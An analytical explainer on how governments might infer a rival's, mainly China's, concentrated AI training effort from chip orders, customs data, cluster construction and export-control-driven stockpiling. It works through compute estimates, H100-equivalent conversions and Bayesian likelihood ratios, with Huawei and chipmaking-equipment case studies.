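# What chip purchases and cluster building reveal about a rival's largest AI training runs

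## What is a concentrated training effort, and why might chip purchases reveal it?

The most capable AI models come from training runs that use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A government that fears a rival's push for advanced AI can seldom observe such a run directly, but it has a better chance of observing the chips, because companies order them from a handful of suppliers, declare them at customs and house them in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The government looks for signs of a concentrated training effort, in which a country or company commits a large share of its AI chips to one training programme. Nearly all the public evidence concerns China as seen from the United States.

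### Chips, memory and clusters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Because accelerators differ widely in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic capacity.

Manufacturers package each advanced accelerator with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of memory, and cannot finish the accelerator without it. *Where the Chips Fall*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) guide to US export controls by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, compares a processor waiting for data to a factory worker who can do nothing until parts arrive. It reports that conventional memory delivers about 25 gigabytes a second and modern HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times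 as much. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied nearly all HBM in 2023, so anyone trying to count the supply has few sellers to watch.

Training creates or improves a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. The same accelerators can usually do both, which is much of why it is hard to tell from a purchase what the chips are for. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a single copy of a model might need only a few dozen chips for inference, but that a popular service needs thousands because so many people use it at once. They cited Google's estimate that inference took 60% of the energy its machine-learning work used from 2019 to 2021, and an estimate of 90% from Amazon's cloud business. Those figures predate ChatGPT and should not be taken as today's shares, but they show that a company can want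 a very large number of chips without planning a large training run.

A large training run needs many chips because it requires a huge amount of arithmetic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations. One H100 working at about 40% of its peak speed would need roughly 1,600 years to do that many operations, while 20,000 of them would need about a month.

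The 20,000 chips have to communicate during training. Usually, each group of chips processes a different portion of the data, works out how the model's internal numbers should change, and exchanges those corrections with the other groups so that all of them continue from the same model. A slow connection leaves expensive chips idle, so developers build clusters, in which a fast network connects the chips so they can work on one job. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not including power for networking, storage and cooling.

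### From order to training run

Several steps separate the decision to buy chips from the start of training, and each tends to produce its own paperwork. The intervals in the table are rough judgements. A buyer that already has an empty data hall and a power connection can install chips within weeks, but one without them may keep chips in crates for a year.

| Step | Records an outsider might find | Rough time before the run |
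|---|---|---|
| Order | Suppliers' sales forecasts and purchase commitments, buyers' spending plans, press reports of licence applications | Six months to more than a year |
| Delivery | Customs declarations, inventories in company accounts | One month to several months |
| Installation | Building permits, power contracts, procurement notices for servers, satellite images | A year or more for a new building; weeks to months for the servers |
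| Networking | Procurement notices and orders for switches and optical links | Weeks to a few months |
| Training | Electricity use and, afterwards, a published model | Already under way |

The steps overlap, since a company may start on the building long before it orders the chips. Memory can come even earlier, because a country that makes its own accelerators has to obtain HBM before it has any finished chips to count. Customs declarations carry an HS code, the international number for a type of good. Analysts can compare the exporter's and importer's separate records of the same trade, known as mirror data, and may find a gap. One possible cause is diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a user or country other than the declared one.

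Earlier signs in this chain tend to be less specific. An order gives the most notice but is compatible with almost any use of the chips. A network that joins tens of thousands of accelerators at one site is much harder to explain as routine stock, but by the time it exists, the run may be only weeks away.

Even a complete view of the building would not show what its computers are used for. Sastry and colleagues noted that most large data centres hold general-purpose computers rather than AI clusters, that a determined owner could hide a facility underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding an AI data centre does not identify the models inside it. Clusters that serve users exchange constant traffic with the internet, whereas training clusters mostly read data from local storage. The operator can easily see this difference, but it does not appear in the customs tables and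 satellite pictures available to a foreign analyst.

### Where the idea comes from

Sastry and colleagues explain why computing power suits this kind of observation. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so an observer can detect and count them, then multiply the count by their published performance to estimate total computing power. Few companies can make advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

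They proposed, among other uses, estimating states' AI capabilities from public information about their computing infrastructure. They regarded the method as coarse, good for telling roughly who has a lot of computing power but insufficient by itself for anything finer. An American executive order of October 2023 went further and required companies to report large clusters to the US government, but a domestic order cannot make a foreign rival disclose its data centres. They also recalled the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure for a larger American missile programme. Overestimating a rival's cluster could plausibly create similar pressure.

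A year later Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, urged states to know reliably where high-end AI chips are. This was part of a non-proliferation plan to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states through licences, records of every resale and visits by enforcement officers. Against a rival great power, they proposed spying on the AI project itself, then sabotaging it if it threatened to give one state dominance. So the paper supports inferring a rival's plans from its purchases less directly than its language about tracking chips might suggest. But they also warned that a state might attack a data centre serving ordinary customers if it mistook it for a bid for dominance, and they wanted inspections and other transparency measures partly to reduce that risk.

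*AI 2027* gives the most explicit picture of the concentrated training effort an analyst would look for. In the scenario, China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026, from smuggled chips, older foreign chips and domestic ones. Its leader then commits to an all-out effort, and the state starts to nationalise AI research. It creates a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre for the leading company. Almost 50% of the country's AI computing power eventually goes to a collective led by that company, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

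Those percentages imply that the collective controls nearly 6% of the world's AI computing power, which would not look remarkable by itself. In the story, this could happen without China buying more chips than before, because only their destination changes. An analyst could miss the whole episode by watching only total imports, but would have strong evidence quite early by watching deliveries to Tianwan.

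The scenario is fiction, and China's published plans for 2026 describe a different approach. In DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says China is responding to chip scarcity by trying to use existing hardware better. The plan calls for more work on a National Unified Computing Power Network, which would pool computing resources across the country through state-backed scheduling platforms. The network could conceivably help a concentrated effort by showing the state which chips it can use, but it doesn't involve moving large numbers of chips to one place. Published plans are weak evidence, though, of what China might be planning in secret.

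### Four other reasons to buy chips

Ordinary commercial demand could also explain a rise in chip purchases. Chinese internet companies need accelerators for chatbots, search, advertising and cloud customers, and to train competing models. If this demand explains the rise, the chips should be spread across several buyers and many sites, and the buyers' spending should bear some relation to their AI business.

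A surge in chip orders may also reflect early buying rather than greater ambition. In pull-forward buying, buyers purchase chips before they need them because they expect supply to stop or prices to rise. Orders jump before an expected restriction and, if the restriction takes effect, drop afterwards. The annual total may hardly change.

Some chip buyers are traders who plan to resell, which is more profitable during a shortage. The first recorded purchase is then weak evidence of who will use the chips, and one large order may end up split among a hundred small installations.

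The remaining possibility is a state reserve. A government, or companies acting on its wishes, may stockpile chips or memory in case supplies are cut off, much as countries store oil. The hardware would sit in warehouses and add little to demand for power. Of the four possibilities, this is the hardest to distinguish from a concentrated effort, because the owner could later use the stockpile to start one.

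A single firm can have more than one of these motives at once. Harithas and Schumacher report evidence of significant stockpiling in China after the first US controls in 2022. That evidence alone is about equally consistent with firms buying chips earlier than planned, building a reserve, or preparing for a large training run.

### Indicators and likelihood ratios

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if the suspected programme exists than if it does not. Its strength depends on how much more likely. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: the probability of the observation if there is a concentrated effort, divided by its probability if there is none. Analysts combine it with what they believed beforehand by a rule that follows from Bayes' theorem:

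posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

As an invented example, suppose an analyst puts the probability of a concentrated training effort at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Chip orders then surge, which the analyst considers 90% likely if the effort exists and 60% likely if it does not. The ratio of those likelihoods is 1.5, so the odds become 1 to 6. The probability rises only to about 14%, because the surge was likely even without a concentrated effort.

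The second of those probabilities takes the most work to estimate, and people tend to neglect it. It is the average probability of the observation under the rival explanations, each weighted by how plausible it is if no concentrated effort exists. Anything that gives ordinary buyers a reason to rush raises that average and moves the ratio towards 1, where the observation carries no information. A surge a month before an expected ban is therefore weaker evidence of a concentrated effort than a surge of the same size in a quiet year.

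### The US controls, by date

For China's purchases, those probabilities shift mainly because of American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them.

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the software and machinery for making them. The chip test combined processing power with the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and stayed within the limit.
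- October 2023: BIS dropped the link-speed test, added a measure of performance relative to chip area and brought the A800 and H800 under control. The licence requirement, in force from 17 November, also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China, a point the bureau confirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker accelerator, for Chinese customers.
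- December 2024: BIS banned sales to China of HBM from the generation known as HBM2E upwards. Huawei's leading AI processors still depended on HBM2E from Samsung, as CSIS noted.
- April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted the trade.
- July 2025: Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant H20 licences, which reopened the way to sales.
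- January 2026: a rule effective on the 15th opened a route for the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include sufficient supply in the United States and testing there by a third party, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets out.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to rented computing. BIS (2026) gave as its purpose to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing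 performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs, and data centres that share work over a network count together towards it.

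## How large a training run could a given stock of chips support?

Four quantities determine how much arithmetic a training run can do:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × seconds of training

An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a format developers commonly use for training. Because of the time they spend waiting, chips in a real cluster fall well short of that peak, and analysts often assume about 40%. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so for 100,000 H100s the sum is

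100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations

The table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger clusters. It compares the results with the training runs for GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok 4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and in mid-2026 listed it as the largest known run.

| H100s | Operations in 100 days at 40% of peak | At 15% of peak | Comparison for the 40% figure |
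|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 times GPT-4 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Two thirds of Grok 4 |
| 600,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 7.7 × 10^26 | Four times Grok 4 |

The 15% column matters for China. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% utilization for runs on the H800, which matches the H100's peak but has slower memory and links. They assumed at most 20% for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers.

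Developers also choose how long a run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A country with half as many chips could do the same amount of training by running them for twice as long, but a developer that waits 200 days for a model risks finishing behind rivals who started later with better chips and methods.

### The largest runs of 2026

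Developers have probably done larger training runs than Grok 4's. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two new-generation models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud, each took roughly 10^27 operations to train. The estimate assumes 200,000 H100s, or a similar amount of Amazon's chips, running at 40% of their 8-bit peak for three months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a similar guess for Mythos by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worked from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. Because both estimates start from the chips a company had, they are better evidence of how large a run it could have done than of the actual size of its run.

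Anthropic's own disclosure suggests smaller runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported a December 2026 statement by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, noted that Mythos and the related Fable models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Nesov guessed that a run Anthropic has put off until January 2027 would need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

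About 29,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 100 days, so an analyst who looks only for clusters of several hundred thousand chips could miss a run on the scale of most 2026 Claude models. As methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes fewer operations. Nesov estimated that methods that became available in 2026 gave about a threefold gain, which would let the same stock of chips train a considerably better model than it could a year earlier. But Epoch AI finds that the number of operations used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A stock that could reproduce last year's best model may therefore be far too small to train one that competes with next year's.

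### H100-equivalents and their traps

Analysts usually convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, converts 1,495,352 H20s into 223,658 H100-equivalents this way, or about 0.15 each. One million H20s would then equal about 150,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak, they could do 5.1 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, about as many as Grok 4's training took.

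That run would be harder to do on a million H20s than on 150,000 H100s, because the owner would have to house, connect and repair nearly seven times as many chips. But the same conversion probably understates what the H20s could do for inference. Running a model involves fetching billions of stored values and doing only a little arithmetic on each, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and the H20 has fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving users. The gap between inference capacity and arithmetic capacity is also widening. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

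Numerical precision complicates comparisons even between good chips. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that can train in 8-bit gets up to twice as many operations from the same cluster. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that a conversion based on 8-bit speed omits this advantage, even though developers have begun to train models in 4-bit.

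Chips differ in how close they come to the peak speeds in their specifications. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), Blablová and Rahman list Huawei's Ascend 910C at 76% of an H100's 16-bit peak, but cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. For ChinaTalk's estimated 650,000 of these chips, using one ratio instead of the other changes the total by more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

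Memory capacity limits how much of a model each chip can hold. If a model and the working data for its training fill 16 terabytes, they need at least 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 250 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each. Splitting a model among more chips increases the traffic between them. Weaker chips thus tend to need more communication, and they also tend to have slower links. The 910B's links carry less than half as much data per second as the H100's.

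Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip fails on average once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every nine hours, and one of 600,000 has a failure about every nine minutes. Because the chips work in step, one failure can halt a large group until engineers replace the chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Blablová and Rahman describe China's domestic chips as prone to defects, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips.

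Combining different kinds of chips in one training run reduces efficiency further. Fast chips sit idle while slow ones finish unless engineers divide the work unevenly, and programs written for Nvidia's software have to be rewritten for Huawei's. Blablová and Rahman report that many Chinese teams avoid this by training on Nvidia chips and using Huawei's Ascend chips to run finished models. Counting both kinds together therefore overstates the computing power those teams have for a training run.

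ChinaTalk illustrates these problems with two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100-equivalents. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a handful of tightly connected data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, mostly old or designed for inference, with only 50,000 of the newest scattered over several clusters. The article concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models.

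This seems right about the direction of the difference but overstates its size. ChinaTalk counts a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, as about 2.5 H100s, so Huaweiopolis's 50,000 best chips might amount to 125,000 H100-equivalents. Together, they could do about 4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, several times what most of the 2026 Claude models took to train. Huaweiopolis is therefore behind mainly because it has scattered its best chips, and a government could bring them together.

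### Why the stock is only a ceiling

Even the best-equipped developers do not use all their chips for one training run. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In principle, that stock could do about 6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, which is 12 times as many as Grok 4's training took and about six times the guess for Spud's.

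AI companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, which leaves less for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Downing reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

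Most R&D computing does not go into the final run either. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate text to train later models, repeat failed runs and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the final runs' share for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. For the first two, both Chinese developers, they compared the R&D computing bills in stock-market filings with the cost of training the models each had released. They estimated that cost by using the training formula in reverse, dividing a model's total operations by the chip's achieved speed to find the chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For OpenAI, they used figures from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

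| Developer | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40% of the estimated training total. Excluding that model's family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds generally.

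Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s spends half its computing budget on R&D and a tenth of that half on final training runs. At 40% of peak, its chips do about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. All its final runs together get about 6 × 10^25 of these, less than a fifth of what a single 100-day run on all the chips could use. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because these are shares of spending, and final runs tend to keep chips busier than experiments do, so they get more operations for the same spending.

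The difference between these two numbers is roughly how much larger a government could make a training run than its rivals expect, without buying more chips. It could order a company to suspend customer services and put nearly all its chips into one run. But cutting all experiments would make the run more likely to fail, unless the government already knew a training recipe that worked.

Idle chips widen the gap further. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, many Chinese companies stopped training new models after a rush to build them in 2023, and demand for inference in 2024 was too small to use the spare capacity. An observer who estimated training directly from chip purchases would have overestimated how much training China did that year.

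The size of a training run also depends on how ownership of the chips is divided. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. In China, dozens of companies share a smaller total. Blablová and Rahman calculated in July 2025 that the country's Ascend chips could in theory do 10^28 operations a year, 20 times as many as training Grok 4 took. But they thought the chips were probably insufficient for a leading model, because many developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Huawei clusters had tended to run inefficiently. Anthropic's later disclosure makes that judgement look less secure, because 10^26 operations would be only a hundredth of the theoretical total. The obstacles they named are mostly organisational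 and software problems, which a determined state might overcome faster than it could build new chip factories.

### Working backwards from use

If analysts know what models a country trains and how much people use them, they can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how many chips the country must have. Because this method needs no customs records or sales figures, it is a useful check on a count of chips.

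In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. His colleague's supply-side count for the newsletter was nearly the same, and they compared results only after finishing.

| Step | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy with inference at any moment | Sum of estimated uses | 237,000 |
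| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% in use | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed total | 431,000 + 128,000 | About 558,000 |
| Whole stock | 558,000 ÷ 20% in use | About 2.8 million |

For training, Corvino took the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added half, because he thought Chinese developers have reasons to understate what they use. He then allowed for several large runs a year at five major companies, smaller programmes at ten others, and five state or military-related developers. The 2,336 hours assume that a training chip is in use for four months a year and runs for 80% of that time. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the whole year's training comes to about 4 × 10^26 operations, slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4 alone.

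The inference figure is a sum of guesses, some much better than others. The largest item, 50,000 H100-equivalents for business customers, comes from OpenAI's published data on its heaviest users and an assumption that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much AI as American ones. Corvino was least confident about the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems, which leave few public traces.

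Estimating how many chips a given amount of use requires is also uncertain. For business customers, Corvino assumed that one H100-equivalent handles 0.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) an hour. A reader of ChinaTalk objected that the Chinese government reports 140 trillion tokens a day, which at that rate would require 7.3 million H100-equivalents. That is 30 times Corvino's figure for inference and more than double his figure for the whole stock. Perhaps the official total includes a great deal of traffic that small models handle with little compute, but the objection shows how much the estimate depends on a single conversion rate.

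The last step, dividing 558,000 by 20%, is the weakest. Corvino based the 20%, the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment, on conversations and commonly proposed ranges. Using 10% would put the stock at 5.6 million, and 30% would put it at 1.9 million. The step also appears to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for work and training chips between runs. Only about 271,000 would be busy at an average moment, and dividing this by 20% gives about 1.4 million. The close match with the supply-side count is therefore weaker confirmation than it first appears.

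For an analyst worried about a concentrated training effort, there is a more basic problem than the size of the error. Visible use accounts for only a fifth of the stock in Corvino's estimate. The other four fifths, which would include any chips a government was holding back for a secret run, rest on an assumption about how many chips are idle.

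## Do buyers rush before export controls whatever they are planning?

A company that expects to lose its chip supply has a reason to buy early, even if it plans only to keep renting computers to its usual customers. An analyst needs to know how large a surge in orders this reason alone could produce before treating a surge as evidence of the company's plans.

### The arithmetic of buying early

A company that buys chips before it needs them ties up money, pays for storage and insurance, and ends up with older chips than it could have bought later. AI chips age quickly, so the last of these is usually the largest cost. The company weighs the total against what it would lose if supply stopped. Buying early pays when

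probability of a ban × loss from having no supply > cost of buying early

Suppose a cloud company will need 10,000 accelerators next year at $10,000 each, or $100 million. A year's interest at 4%, close to the rate Huawei's *2020 Annual Report* gives for its fixed-rate long-term borrowing, is $4 million. Assume storage and insurance cost another $1 million and the chips lose $15 million in value as newer ones appear. Buying a year early then adds $20 million to the bill. If a ban arrives and the company has no stock, it has to pay resellers double, an extra $100 million.

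With these numbers, the company should buy early if it thinks a ban is more than 20% likely. If a press report convinces it that the chance is 60%, it can avoid an expected loss of $60 million by spending $20 million. Each further year of storage costs about another $20 million, so it could justify buying up to three years ahead, although few companies can forecast their needs that far.

If a company that normally buys 2,500 chips a quarter adds all of next year's 10,000 to one quarter's order, that order is five times its usual size. The company then buys none for a year. Over the five quarters it buys 12,500 chips, as many as it would have bought without the fear of export controls.

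This calculation does not depend on the company having a special training programme. A company with one would probably expect to lose more from a ban, so it would also rush, and perhaps buy more.

### Huawei before the 2020 cut-off

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, built up its inventory over several years. The table shows the value of its raw materials, including bought-in components, from its annual reports for 2018, 2020 and 2021.

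| End of year | Raw materials, billion yuan | As a share of the year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.0 | 3.1% |
| 2018 | 35.4 | 4.9% |
| 2019 | 58.5 | 6.8% |
| 2020 | 89.2 (about $13.7 billion) | 10.0% |
| 2021 | 91.6 | 14.4% |

Huawei began stockpiling at the end of 2018, after Canada arrested its finance chief, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting*. Huawei's accounts suggest an earlier start, since its raw materials nearly doubled over 2018 and the arrest came only a month before the year ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei’s Chip Stockpiling Bring China’s 2018 Trade Surplus Down?* cites reports that Huawei gathered between three months' and a year's supply, with unusually high demand in the second half of 2018. It describes the threat of US sanctions on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, as a warning to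 every large Chinese electronics importer. Huawei normally accounted for 8% to 9% of world chip demand, by one analyst's estimate, so its stockpiling could plausibly have affected China's trade figures. But chip prices were also rising, so the value of imports is a poor guide to the number of chips.

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. A year later it moved to stop foreign factories that use American technology from making chips for Huawei. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* reports that the factories had 120 days to ship existing orders, and quotes a Chinese industry expert's estimate that Huawei's last rush order covered about half a year. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020)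 cites a Nikkei report that Huawei by then had one and a half to two years' supply of its most important Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips.

TSMC had been raising output of Huawei's base-station chips since late 2019 and shipped more than two million of them before the cut-off in September 2020. The orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand, according to a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral. Stockpiling could therefore look like growing demand even to the manufacturer, which knew the customer and the exact chip.

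The stock helped some of Huawei's businesses more than others. The company told Chinese phone networks that it could keep building base stations through 2021 and beyond. Its phone business was already shrinking, and *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) reported an analyst's estimate that the phone chips would run out by the middle of 2021. Barrett also blamed the buying rush for a 61.5% fall in Huawei's operating cash flow in 2020. Huawei attributed the fall to investment in cloud services and research, higher depreciation and a drop in what it owed suppliers. The last might partly reflect the rush, but the accounts do not list that effect separately.

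In 2020 Huawei wrote down its inventories by 11.3 billion yuan, three times as much as the year before. It also held 15.4 billion yuan in provisions against supply contracts it could not cancel. It explained that the US measures might prevent it from using some of the materials in production.

Huawei's total inventories hardly changed during 2020, but its raw materials rose by 31 billion yuan, the largest build-up of the whole episode. The rise doesn't show in the total because finished goods fell by 18 billion yuan and other items also fell.

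### Orders for the A800 and H800

In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Malay Mail (2023). About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest for delivery in 2024. The A800 and H800 fell just within the October 2022 limits, so buyers had good reason to expect Washington to tighten the limits.

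Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation, that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). The orders also came less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when companies everywhere wanted more accelerators. Fear of a ban and real growth in demand probably both contributed, but the size of the orders cannot show how much each did.

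The new rule was announced in October. Lim (2023) reported in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the rule took effect in mid-November. The government then told the company that the rule applied to its chips immediately, which put more than $5 billion of 2024 orders at risk. An analyst who counted every order as a delivered chip could have overestimated China's new supply several times over.

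Sales of the two chips to China then stopped, but that doesn't show why the companies had wanted them, because a ban stops sales however keen the buyers are. Nvidia's replacement, the H20, later led to another wave of buying.

### Chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 2024

China's imports of chipmaking machines offer better evidence, because customs offices record them monthly and many kinds stayed on sale after the controls. The most closely watched are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. According to CSIS, the Netherlands agreed in March 2023, after the US controls of October 2022, to restrict the most advanced of its older, deep-ultraviolet machines. Japan also tightened its rules. Dutch exporters needed licences from September, and buyers expected the full restrictions in January 2024.

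Imports climbed as those dates approached. China bought $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*. From July to September, imports rose 93% to $8.7 billion, according to Nikkei's customs analysis, relayed by China Economic Review. Lithography imports nearly quadrupled, and those from the Netherlands grew more than sixfold. In October, equipment imports reached $4.3 billion, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, the journalist Ann Cao reported. China's total imports from the Netherlands rose 29.5% that month, while its trade with the European Union as a whole declined, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*.

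Over the whole of 2023, imports rose only 14%, or about $5 billion, to nearly $40 billion, according to TrendForce's *China’s Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024). The rise from July to October was around $6 billion. If the press analyses counted roughly the same goods, imports in the other eight months must have been slightly lower than in 2022. Much of the surge was therefore a change in when China bought equipment during the year.

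Rhodium Group concluded in *Slaying Self-Reliance* that Chinese factories had also shifted to more advanced lithography machines. It used customs data to calculate that the average price of the lithography systems China imported rose more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024. The world average for comparable machines from ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, rose about 20%.

### Telling a rush from a lasting rise

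Three episodes are too few to give a precise base rate. They are also a biased sample, because a deadline that nobody rushed to beat would not have made headlines. Still, they suggest that a surge before a credible deadline is very likely even without a special programme. The analyst in the earlier invented example put that probability at 60%. If it is 85% instead, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, and the surge raises a 10% suspicion only to about 10.5%.

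To learn more, the analyst has to look at the pattern of buying as well as its size.

| Evidence | If buyers are only early | If demand has risen for good |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases after the deadline | Fall below the old level | Stay high where sales remain legal |
| Buyers | Everyone who faces the ban | Those with new projects |
| Where the goods go | Warehouses | Factories or data halls |
| Timing | Follows news of coming rules | Follows construction and budgets |

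Equipment imports did not slump as expected. In December 2024, nearly a year after the Dutch deadline, Rhodium described the previous two years as a time of historic sales in China for foreign toolmakers. The average price of imported lithography systems peaked in late 2023 and then levelled off. This would make sense if the controls cut off some of the best machines while demand for the others held up. But Chinese factories also faced the threat of new US rules throughout 2024, and those arrived in December. When buyers face one deadline after another, their purchases may never slump.

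The evidence on buyers is mixed. Toolmakers attributed their sales to the many Chinese factories making older kinds of chip, and Rhodium expected China to add more of that capacity over the next few years than the rest of the world combined. But the shift to expensive machines was especially strong in Shanghai, which has the most advanced production lines of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and in Shenzhen, where Huawei was building a network of chip factories. That looks more like a programme than a general rush, though a programme to make chips rather than to train a model.

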